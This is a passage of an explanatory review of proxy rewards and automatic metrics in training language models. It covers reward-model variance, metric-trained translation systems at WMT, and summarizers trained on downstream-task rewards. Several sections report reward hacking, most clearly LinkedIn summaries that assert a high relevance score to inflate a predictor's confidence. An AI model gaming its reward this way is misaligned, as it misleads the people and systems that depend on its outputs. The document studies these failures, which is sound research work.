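GRPO does some of this rescaling automatically. It would treat rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 the same as 0, 1, 2 and 3. This should help when the only problem is that rewards are close together, but not when the policy rarely gives good answers. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold in practice with GRPO.

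### Testing variance against accuracy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward because collecting human ratings for every policy would have been too expensive. They trained five other reward models to imitate it. The training data contained different shares of answers written by the policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the other answers came from a public dataset. The researchers also made a version of the true reward that ranks all answers correctly but with smaller differences between their scores.

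| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy on each reward with a method that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of these less accurate models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. However, gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner, and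 with longer training the true reward could fall, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised policies.

After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had built to be accurate and slow. Among the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers fall together down the table, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more in reward models that developers would normally train. It does show that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading, because the reward model with the highest such accuracy among the five had the lowest accuracy on the answers it scored during training.

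Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues proved that such cases exist, using two reward models that each favour a different good answer. A policy learns very slowly from a reward model if it almost never gives the answer that model favours. Razin and colleagues then trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the first version of RewardBench, and found that the best reward model varied by policy. This might explain why Malik's team got poor results from reward models built on a different line of models from the policy, although the team did not measure variance in those runs.

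High variance was not enough either. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose more during training than any other model's. But it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

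## Translation contests in which metric-trained systems met human judges

Most of the experiments with language models took place in a single laboratory, and few had many human judges. By contrast, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which dozens of independent teams translate the same texts and professional annotators rate the results. Many teams now train their systems on the metrics that researchers use to evaluate translations, so the contest shows how people rate those systems.

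### Two rankings of the same systems

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected translations from another 24, mostly general-purpose language models. People could not rate them all, so the organisers first ranked the systems with an automatic score called AutoRank, then chose about 18 per language pair for human evaluation.

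For most language pairs, AutoRank combines five metrics. Three are networks trained to predict human ratings: XCOMET and MetricX compare a translation with a human reference, while CometKiwi uses only the source text and the translation. The other two are ratings by the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which receive the GEMBA-ESA prompt and no reference. The organisers put the five averages on a common scale, combine them, and rescale the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. An AutoRank of 4.4 therefore shows where a system falls on this scale rather than its place in the order.

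For 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, annotators highlighted each error in a passage, marked it as minor or major, and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For the other two pairs, they also classified the errors, and a formula converted the errors into a penalty. The organisers counted systems as tied when a significance test found no difference between them.

### The winner of the automatic ranking

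Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but the human annotators disagreed with this ranking. Each pair of columns in the table gives AutoRank (lower is better) and then the average human score (higher is better) for translations from English.

| System | Czech, AutoRank | Czech, people | Icelandic, AutoRank | Icelandic, people | Japanese, AutoRank | Japanese, people |
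|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 87.1 | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.0 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 88.7 | 1.8 | 77.6 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 1.9 | 68.0 | 2.9 | 83.7 |
| Claude 4 | 9.0 | 79.6 | 5.2 | 47.8 | 5.8 | 79.3 |
| Human translation | | 84.5 | | 87.5 | | 89.2 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the winning group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, counting only machine systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT was in that group for three: English to Korean, English to Italian and Czech to Ukrainian.

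Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems. That is true for Icelandic and Japanese, but the gap was small in several other pairs. In a typical pair, its human score was the fourth highest among the machine systems. Among systems with published weights and at most 20 billion parameters, it did best in 10 pairs. The metrics correctly identified it as a strong system for its size, but ranked it too high by placing it first in almost every pair.

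Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations were not broken, unlike the summaries Paulus and colleagues got from training on ROUGE-L. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 of the English-to-Serbian documents and also marked especially idiomatic passages, which made up 3.5% of the words in Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations and 1.0% in GPT-4.1's. The researcher scored Shy-hunyuan-MT at 85.8, GPT-4.1 at 82.8 and Gemini at 87.4. The official annotators had put GPT-4.1 well ahead of the other two on the same documents, so human rankings of good systems are uncertain too.

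### What Tencent trained it on

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the training. After a supervised stage, they used GRPO with the reward

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

where the last term is a rating by the language model DeepSeek-V3. For the contest, the system wrote five candidate translations of each text. A second model, trained on the same reward, then chose one or combined them into a new translation.

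Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), which covers the same family of models, states that the reward used XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the XCOMET network in AutoRank, and that the prompt for DeepSeek came from GEMBA. The developers had also used CometKiwi to filter the training data. Of AutoRank's five metrics, only MetricX has no counterpart among these.

The system gained its lead on the trained networks. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), Shy-hunyuan-MT has the best English-to-Czech score on all three of them, including MetricX, but both language-model judges rank it third. Its first place on MetricX could mean that training on XCOMET improved the translations, or that the two networks share some errors.

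The technical report also mentions that models tended to repeat themselves late in reinforcement learning, which could ruin the training. The quality scores alone did not prevent this, and the developers added a penalty for repetition.

Tencent's own evaluation relied partly on the same metrics as its training. On translation between Mandarin and four minority languages of China, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.608 on XCOMET-XXL, against 0.581 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On CometKiwi, which was not in the reward, Gemini led by 0.542 to 0.416. A reader who saw only the XCOMET-XXL scores would think that Tencent's model was clearly ahead. Both metrics may be unreliable for languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur.

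The technical report states that Tencent's models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25. This result matches the automatic ranking, not the human ranking that the organisers published later.

### What the contest cannot show

The contest doesn't show what would have happened if Tencent had trained the same system without these metrics. Gemini is a different model, probably a much larger one, and it reasoned before translating. Its higher human score could come from any of these differences. Training on XCOMET may even have improved Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations while raising its metric scores by more than the improvement justified.

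AutoRank also scores each passage separately, while the annotators saw passages as parts of a document. A system that translates names or forms of address inconsistently might therefore score lower with the annotators but not with the metrics, however it was trained.

English to Egyptian Arabic is an extreme case with another explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1.0 but a human score of 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 had a human score of 77.0. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that are not given the target language can miss this error. The GEMBA-ESA prompt names the target language. When GPT-4.1 scored translations with that prompt, its top five machine systems were the same as the annotators', but in a different order.

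One pair of entries comes closer to a controlled comparison. Command A is a language model from Cohere, and CommandA-WMT is a version tuned for the contest with preference training and minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a metric to choose among candidate translations. Human judges rated both in seven language pairs, excluding Maasai, for which even the human translations scored below 10. The tuned version had the better AutoRank in all seven and the better human score in five. For English to Czech, its human score was 82.6 and the original's was 76.4.

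In Egyptian Arabic, however, the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. All three trained networks gave the tuned version higher scores, although GPT-4.1's rating fell from 80.0 to 75.4. The tuning may have moved the model towards standard Arabic, which the networks did not penalize. Cohere changed both the training and the decoding, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

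A translation model can produce many acceptable translations of a text, and its most probable one is not always the best. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric to choose among them:

1. Sample a number of translations from the model, for instance 20.
2. Take one of them as the candidate, and treat the others as if they were reference translations.
3. Calculate the candidate's metric score against each of the others, and average the scores.
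4. Do the same for every other translation in the sample.
5. Output the one with the highest average.

Suppose a model has produced three translations, with these invented scores against one another:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.80 | | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | | 0.40 |

MBR decoding outputs A, the candidate most similar to the others. "Bayes risk" means expected loss, and a candidate's average similarity to the others estimates how well it would score against a reference the system cannot see. The general sentence was the best choice in the example of the three journalists for the same reason.

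MBR decoding works without the real reference, which best-of-n sampling with ROUGE needs. But it uses a particular metric to choose the output, so that metric's score may exaggerate the improvement.

Optimising for a metric seems to have inflated a system's automatic scores at WMT in 2024. A version of the translation model Tower-v2 used MBR decoding with COMET, an earlier network related to XCOMET. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that this system ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. The paper uses the term "metric interference" for the problem of evaluating a system with the same metric that shaped its output, or with a related one.

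### The same model with different metrics

Pombal's team tested interference on a fixed translation model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2. They compared its ordinary output, produced by taking the most probable word at each step, with its output from MBR decoding over 20 candidates. They repeated this with four metrics, BLEU, chrF, COMET and BLEURT. chrF is similar to BLEU but counts short sequences of characters instead of words, while COMET and BLEURT are trained networks. The table gives the results for English to Chinese, scored against real references except in the last column.

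| Metric used to choose | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary output) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Choosing translations by COMET score raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Earlier research suggests that when COMET rises by more than one point, people are normally more than 90% likely to prefer the new system. Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high here, because the translations were chosen using COMET.

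A good paraphrase also lowers chrF, so the fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations became worse. Several earlier studies found that people preferred translations from MBR decoding with trained metrics to ordinary output. The table shows that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the metric, but it doesn't show how much the translations improved for readers.

The effect was also strongest for English to Chinese. In the other three directions tested, choosing by COMET lowered chrF by only about 1 point, and BLEURT rose slightly instead of falling.

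When the number of candidates increased from 20 to 50, choosing by COMET raised COMET further, to 88.72, and chrF also rose slightly, to 40.35. MBR decoding may be safer than best-of-n sampling with ROUGE, which Stiennon and colleagues used, because it favours translations that resemble many others, and a bizarre output is unlikely to do so. But 50 candidates is also far fewer than the largest number Stiennon and colleagues tried.

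### Related metrics and language-model judges

Researchers often try to avoid interference by optimising with one metric and evaluating with another. This works poorly if the two metrics make similar mistakes. COMET and BLEURT scores for translations of the same sentence have a rank correlation of 0.75, partly because developers train such neural metrics on similar data.

Pombal and colleagues looked for shared errors by comparing changes in COMET and chrF sentence by sentence. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without using any metric to choose translations, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the smaller model instead used MBR decoding with COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and COMET tended to rise even where chrF did not change. Choosing translations by BLEURT distorted COMET similarly, but less.

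The same kind of distortion appeared between COMET and human ratings in the 2024 contest data. That comparison used different systems, so it is less controlled than the one between metrics. The 20-candidate experiment had no human ratings of the different outputs.

Language-model judges were no more reliable for choosing translations. For Chinese to English, choosing translations by their Prometheus 2 ratings raised the average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, rated these translations only slightly higher than the ordinary output. When InstructScore was used to choose the translations, its own rating rose much more, and COMET and chrF again fell.

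### Filtering the training data

Metrics can also influence a system less directly, by selecting its training examples. Pombal's team took a pool of 10 million translated texts and trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 of them. They chose the examples at random or took those with the highest scores on one of three metrics that need no reference. These are the results for English to Chinese, with lower scores better for MetricX:

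| Training examples chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each filter gave the best score on its own metric, so we can't tell from these results which filter is best. But nearly every score improved over random choice, including most of the chrF scores. CometKiwi filtering improved all nine scores the team calculated, in all four translation directions. This makes a real improvement much more likely than when COMET rises and chrF falls.

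Filtering probably does less harm because the metric is never used to choose among the system's own translations. Filtering is also an easier task, since a pool of millions of texts contains many bad translations, and metrics are better at detecting these than at ranking several good ones.

The other two filters were less reliable. For English to German, XCOMET filtering raised the model's XCOMET score from 61.23 to 63.00 but lowered chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. For German to English, the model trained on examples filtered with MetricX scored worse even on MetricX.

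### Correcting the inflated scores

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It estimates what COMET score a translation would get if COMET had not helped to choose it:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
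4. Use that model's predictions in place of COMET when comparing systems.

If MBR decoding raises COMET but barely changes the other scores, the predicted COMET score will also barely change. The correction is incomplete because interference also inflates some of the other scores.

They tested it on the 2024 contest data, using every pair of systems that included the COMET-based version of Tower-v2. For each pair, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on which system did better and how clearly. The same kind of test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. The agreement for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so it is lowest when the two tests clearly favour different systems. The last column includes only comparisons with three of the strongest language models.

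| Method | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST has the highest agreement, but its lead over uncorrected COMET is only 0.0001 across all pairs and 0.007 among strong systems. The two tied on the strong systems in six of the 11 language pairs. Switching to XCOMET, MetricX or AutoRank, as is usually advised, did no better than keeping the metric that had chosen the translations, which may be the more useful result.

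The correction helped little where all the trained metrics failed. For strong systems translating English to Japanese, it raised agreement with human judges from 0.30 to 0.32, while chrF reached 0.70. This doesn't mean chrF is a better metric in general, because choosing translations by COMET lowers their chrF, so chrF will look accurate wherever people also rated Tower-v2 below its rivals.

### Human ratings for every system in 2026

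The contest used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, so interference could affect the results in a second way. A system trained on the metrics could take a better system's place in the human evaluation, and systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official result.

The 2025 results for Egyptian Arabic show that this screening could have excluded a good system. IRB-MT had a worse AutoRank than five systems that were excluded, and qualified only because the organisers reserved eight places for small open models. Human judges then ranked it sixth among the machine systems, far above the four with the best AutoRanks.

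In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system in that year's contest, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The WMT (2026) rules allow the organisers to leave out obviously broken systems and, if there are too many entries, the worst entries outside the small open-model category. The organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. They planned a contrastive evaluation, in which annotators judge several translations of the same text together.

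*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the contest's 2026 entries with an automatic metric called FACET, so its ranking is not the human judges' ranking. The FACET ranking has Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom.

In FACET's scoring, translations that people made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for those they wrote from scratch. Correcting a machine's draft may produce better translations, or the metric may favour text that began as machine output. The paper leaves that question to the official human evaluation.

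## Summaries judged by the system that uses them

When a summary is the input to another program, researchers can judge the summary by how well that program performs its task. The test needs no human judges and can be run on thousands of cases. Developers can also use the result for training, by rewarding the summarizer for the other program's success instead of for overlap with a reference summary.

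### GSum's oracle guidance

In GSum, the guided system on which Xu and Lapata tried their labels, a writer network reads the article together with a selection of its sentences. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *GSum*, trained the writer with greedy oracle sentences as guidance. At test time the writer gets a trained extractor's picks instead. These are the scores of a BERT-based writer on CNN/DailyMail:

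| Guidance in training | Guidance at test time | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.58 |
| Oracle | Oracle | 55.18 |
| Oracle | Extractor | 43.78 |
| Extractor | Extractor | 41.61 |
| Extractor | Oracle | 43.07 |

The oracle-trained writer scores 11.40 points lower when guided by the extractor's sentences than by the oracle's. Its summaries are about as good as the sentences that guide it, which on their own score 55.76 when they come from the oracle and 43.25 when they come from the extractor.

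When Dou and colleagues trained the writer on the kind of guidance it would get in use, the benefit of guidance almost disappeared. They suggest that the extractor's picks are too loosely related to the reference for the writer to learn to rely on them. The last row supports this, because even perfect guidance raised that writer's score by only 1.46. Information that is missing at test time can therefore help in training when it is an input, but oracle labels are a target that the network has to predict.

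Oracle scores were still a poor way to choose between types of guidance. With oracle guidance, subject-relation-object triples gave a ROUGE-1 of 45.96 and keywords gave 45.08. With automatically predicted guidance, keywords gave 42.21, while triples gave 41.40, which was slightly worse than using no guidance. Similarly, the higher-scoring beam-search oracles barely helped GSum in Xu and Lapata's tests.

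Sentence guidance improved human ratings as well as ROUGE. On 100 articles, raters gave the guided summaries 2.39 out of 3 for faithfulness to the article, compared with 2.12 for the unguided ones.

### Better retrieval without better answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question, and a language model, called the reader, uses them to answer it. Developers usually judge the search by its recall (the share of needed documents it finds) or its precision (the share of its results that are relevant).

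*MAM-AI* (2026) tested a system of this kind, built for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Replacing the network that matches questions to passages raised precision on a set of Kenyan queries from 0.270 to 0.396. But the share of key facts that appeared in the answers stayed at about 0.125, and was higher with no retrieval.

One possible reason is that the reader model often has room for only part of what the search finds. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model 160 tokens of evidence for each question in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from several documents. Recall among the top five results explained 8.5% of the variance in answer scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. Adding whether the answer appeared in the 160 tokens raised this to 25.7%. Even when the search had found every needed document, the answer was missing from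 those tokens 27% of the time. The average score in those cases was 0.20, compared with 0.61 when the answer was present.

These figures are correlations, and some questions may be easier both to find evidence for and to answer. In a more direct test on a second dataset, Bala changed how the system chose snippets, which raised the share of needed documents represented in the reader's text by 0.054. However, the answer appeared in that text no more often, and the average answer score barely changed (−0.008).

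Irrelevant passages can also reduce accuracy. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six language models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were highly misleading than when they were weakly misleading. Standard retrieval metrics give both cases the same score. A better search system may make this problem worse. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that systems with higher precision also returned more misleading passages, and *The Distracting Effect* (2025) suggests that an irrelevant passage the search system ranks as relevant is also likely to mislead the model that reads it.

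*RARE* (2026) found much higher accuracy on questions for which the search had returned all the needed evidence, and concluded that retrieval quality is the main influence on the answers. But this compares different questions, so it doesn't show how much a given improvement in the search would help.

### Restoring hidden parts of an agent's history

AI agents that work through a task in many steps build up histories too long to reread each time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a small summarizer, with 2 billion parameters, to replace the older part of the history with a short text. The reward comes from a fill-in-the-blanks test:

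1. The summarizer writes a summary S of the old history.
2. The training program hides a random half of that history, in blocks of about 512 tokens.
3. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model tries to restore the hidden blocks from S and the text that is still visible.
4. A language-model judge gives each restored block a recall r, the share of the original content it recovers, and a precision p, the share of its own content that the original supports.

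The reward, which the summarizer learns to raise through GRPO, is

R(S) = average of (r + p) − λ × |S| / L

where |S| is the length of the summary, L is the maximum length and λ is 0.1. Without the last term, the summarizer could do well by copying as much of the history as possible. With it, a sentence that takes up a tenth of the allowance costs 0.01 and is worth including only if it raises the average of r + p by more than that.

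Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with a simpler one, a language model's direct rating of the summary, while keeping the starting model, training data and length penalty the same. The three tests were web research, fixing software and answering questions about long chat histories. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the agent in the first two.

| Memory | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
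|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 | 0.56 | |
| Small summarizer, untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on direct ratings | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Training on direct ratings raised scores on both agent tasks but lowered them on chat histories, while training on reconstruction raised scores on all three. With SumOne, the agent came within 0.04 of its full-history score on both tasks, and the cost fell from $0.170 to $0.038 per research question and from $0.286 to $0.071 per software task. On chat histories, however, the summaries lost much of the information.

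Reconstruction is still a proxy, because no agent performs a task during training. The reward gives a hidden block of irrelevant tool output the same weight as one containing the user's main request. The length penalty also needs tuning. With λ at 0.01, the summaries were needlessly long, and with λ at 0.2, the scores fell to 0.45 on DeepSearchQA and 0.38 on LongMemEval-S.

### Passing task success back to each update

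*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) used success at the task itself as a reward. Its summarizer reads a scientific paper in chunks of 500 tokens and, after each chunk, rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens. At the end, a frozen language model answers five multiple-choice questions using only the summary. A correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1/3, so random guessing scores zero on average.

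This reward arrives late. A training paper can have 20 chunks, and the final score doesn't show which of the 20 updates kept a useful result or discarded one. MaxIM therefore adds rewards after every update. They come from a critic, a separate network trained on papers for which the correct answers are available. The main one is

log q(answer | summary) − log q(answer | no summary)

averaged over the tokens of the correct answer, where q is the critic's probability. If the summary doubles the probability of each token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. Subtracting the second term keeps easy questions from earning a high reward whatever the summary contains.

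A summarizer could raise this reward by inventing plausible claims that point to the right answer. A second reward discourages this by comparing how probable the summary's words are when the model sees the previous summary and the new chunk with how probable they are when it doesn't. Each update gets credit for its own rewards and for discounted later ones. Midway through training, the critic's rewards shrink to zero, leaving only the task score.

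The table gives the average score on 338 test papers, as a percentage of the maximum. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.5 points.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3 |
| Imitating the updates with the best immediate reward | 29.1 |
| Critic's rewards only | 50.3 |
| Task score only | 54.4 |
| Both | 66.4 |

Choosing each update by its immediate reward did not help, probably because a summary with limited space has to leave room for what comes later. Combining the two kinds of reward helped most with details from early in the paper. On questions about chunks 3 to 7, the combination scored 48.6, compared with 32.2 for training on the task score alone.

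The size of the lead depends on when the critic's rewards fade out. The score was about 61 when the rewards faded earlier or later, and 57.1 when they did not fade. On the 44 validation papers, scores under these schedules differed by less than 3 points, so the 12-point lead on the test papers may be larger than a developer should expect.

A second experiment shows that training on a task reward can lower user satisfaction. The summarizer keeps notes on a user's goals and preferences for an assistant that otherwise sees only the latest exchange. The task reward is the accuracy of the notes at the end of the conversation. Training on this reward alone produced notes that scored 8.79 out of 10, close to MaxIM's 9.00. But compared with having no notes, these notes lowered user satisfaction with the assistant by 0.30 points, while MaxIM's raised it by 0.05.

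Jeong and colleagues explain that the reward allowed errors earlier in the conversation, when the assistant was already acting on the notes. The users were simulated and GPT-4.1 supplied the satisfaction ratings, so MaxIM's small gain is weak evidence about real users. But the experiment shows that notes can be accurate by the end of a conversation and still have made the assistant perform worse earlier in it.

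### Predicting a student's answers

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) applies a similar idea to teaching. One language model, the encoder, reads a student's answers to 50 questions and describes what the student knows. A second, frozen model, the decoder, receives only this description and predicts whether the student will get each of 20 other questions right. The encoder's reward is the decoder's accuracy.

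Training a 12-billion-parameter encoder on 800 simulated students, each with a known set of skills and misconceptions, raised prediction accuracy on new students from about 78% to 85%, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. The gains over GPT-4o were largest for students with two or more misconceptions, whose answers are harder to predict.

Teachers would also want to know what the misconceptions are. A GPT-5 judge compared the descriptions with each student's true misconceptions and found no significant change in how many the descriptions identified. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to name any misconceptions. NeuralCDM, an older kind of model that gives only a numerical proficiency for each skill, predicted 90% of the simulated students' answers correctly.

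Directly rewarding mentions of misconceptions is easy but not very informative, because an invented misconception earns the same reward as a real one. When Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded the use of the word "misconception", the share of descriptions containing it soon rose from under 80% to over 95%.

### Rewarding confidence in job predictions

In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize LinkedIn members' profiles and job-search activity for the systems that recommend jobs. During training, a larger frozen model used each summary and a job advertisement to predict whether the member would apply.

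The simplest reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. An alternative used the predictor's confidence:

reward = log p(correct outcome) − log p(other outcome)

This reward is 0.41 when the predictor gives the correct outcome a probability of 60% and 4.60 when it gives 99%, although the prediction is the same. Taking the predictor's confidence into account should make learning easier, but it also rewards text that makes the predictor more certain than the evidence justifies. One resulting summary includes the claim that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high", which describes the desired prediction more than the member.

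Arora and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and report that the summaries focused on members' activity at the expense of other sources. Coverage as measured by their language-model judge fell only slightly, though, from 80.7% of sources reflected in the summaries with the simple reward to 80.1%. Accuracy fell more, from 89.5% to 84.7%, and conciseness fell from 94% to 75%.

Even the simple reward needed extra rules. Summaries grew rapidly during training until the team added a penalty of 0.00001 × (length − 150)² for those over 150 tokens. The penalty is 0.1 at 250 tokens and 0.9 at 450. Some summaries also ended with a list of jobs the member might like, which did part of the prediction in the summary itself and wasn't always grounded in the member's data. The list always came in a new paragraph, so the team penalized any summary with more than one paragraph.

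With these rules in place, the summaries also helped LinkedIn's production system, which uses a different predictor from the one in training. The team measured this predictor's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC was 0.743 with the usual hand-crafted text, the same with summaries from an untrained model, 0.747 with the raw text, and 0.769 with summaries trained on the simple reward. In a two-week test on live traffic, job applications rose by 1.2%. This is strong evidence that the training helped the recommender, though more applications may not mean that members found more suitable jobs.

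### Cost and dependence on the reader

Rewards based on use take a lot of computation. In SumOne's training, the 9-billion-parameter model restored half of a history for each of 48 summaries per step, over 600 steps, and the judge then checked every restored block. LinkedIn's team gave half of its 16 training GPUs to the reward model. A greedy oracle search needs only word counts, and developers can run it once before training. MaxIM's critic saves some work by scoring existing text instead of generating new text, but it needs its own training data. All this extra work ends with training, since only the summarizer is needed afterwards.

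The measured value of a summary also depends on the decoder, the model that uses it. Berthon and van der Schaar paired GPT-4o as the encoder with five decoders, and prediction accuracy ranged from 71.5% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 82.1% with GPT-4o-mini. A low reward may therefore reflect a weak decoder, and training could adapt the summaries to that decoder's weaknesses.

SumOne's summaries worked well for other agent models. Zhang and colleagues tested the same summarizer with five agent models on two benchmarks, and the agents scored higher with its summaries than with their own in all ten comparisons. Individual margins can be small, as the difference between 0.59 and 0.56 on SWE-bench Verified is only about one standard error if they ran all 500 tasks, but ten wins out of ten are unlikely to be chance.

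Comparisons between the summaries and the full history gave more varied results. On DeepSearchQA, replacing the full history with summaries raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 0.38 to 0.46 but lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 0.74 to 0.66. Shortening the history may have removed text that distracted GPT-6 Luna and information that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could have used.
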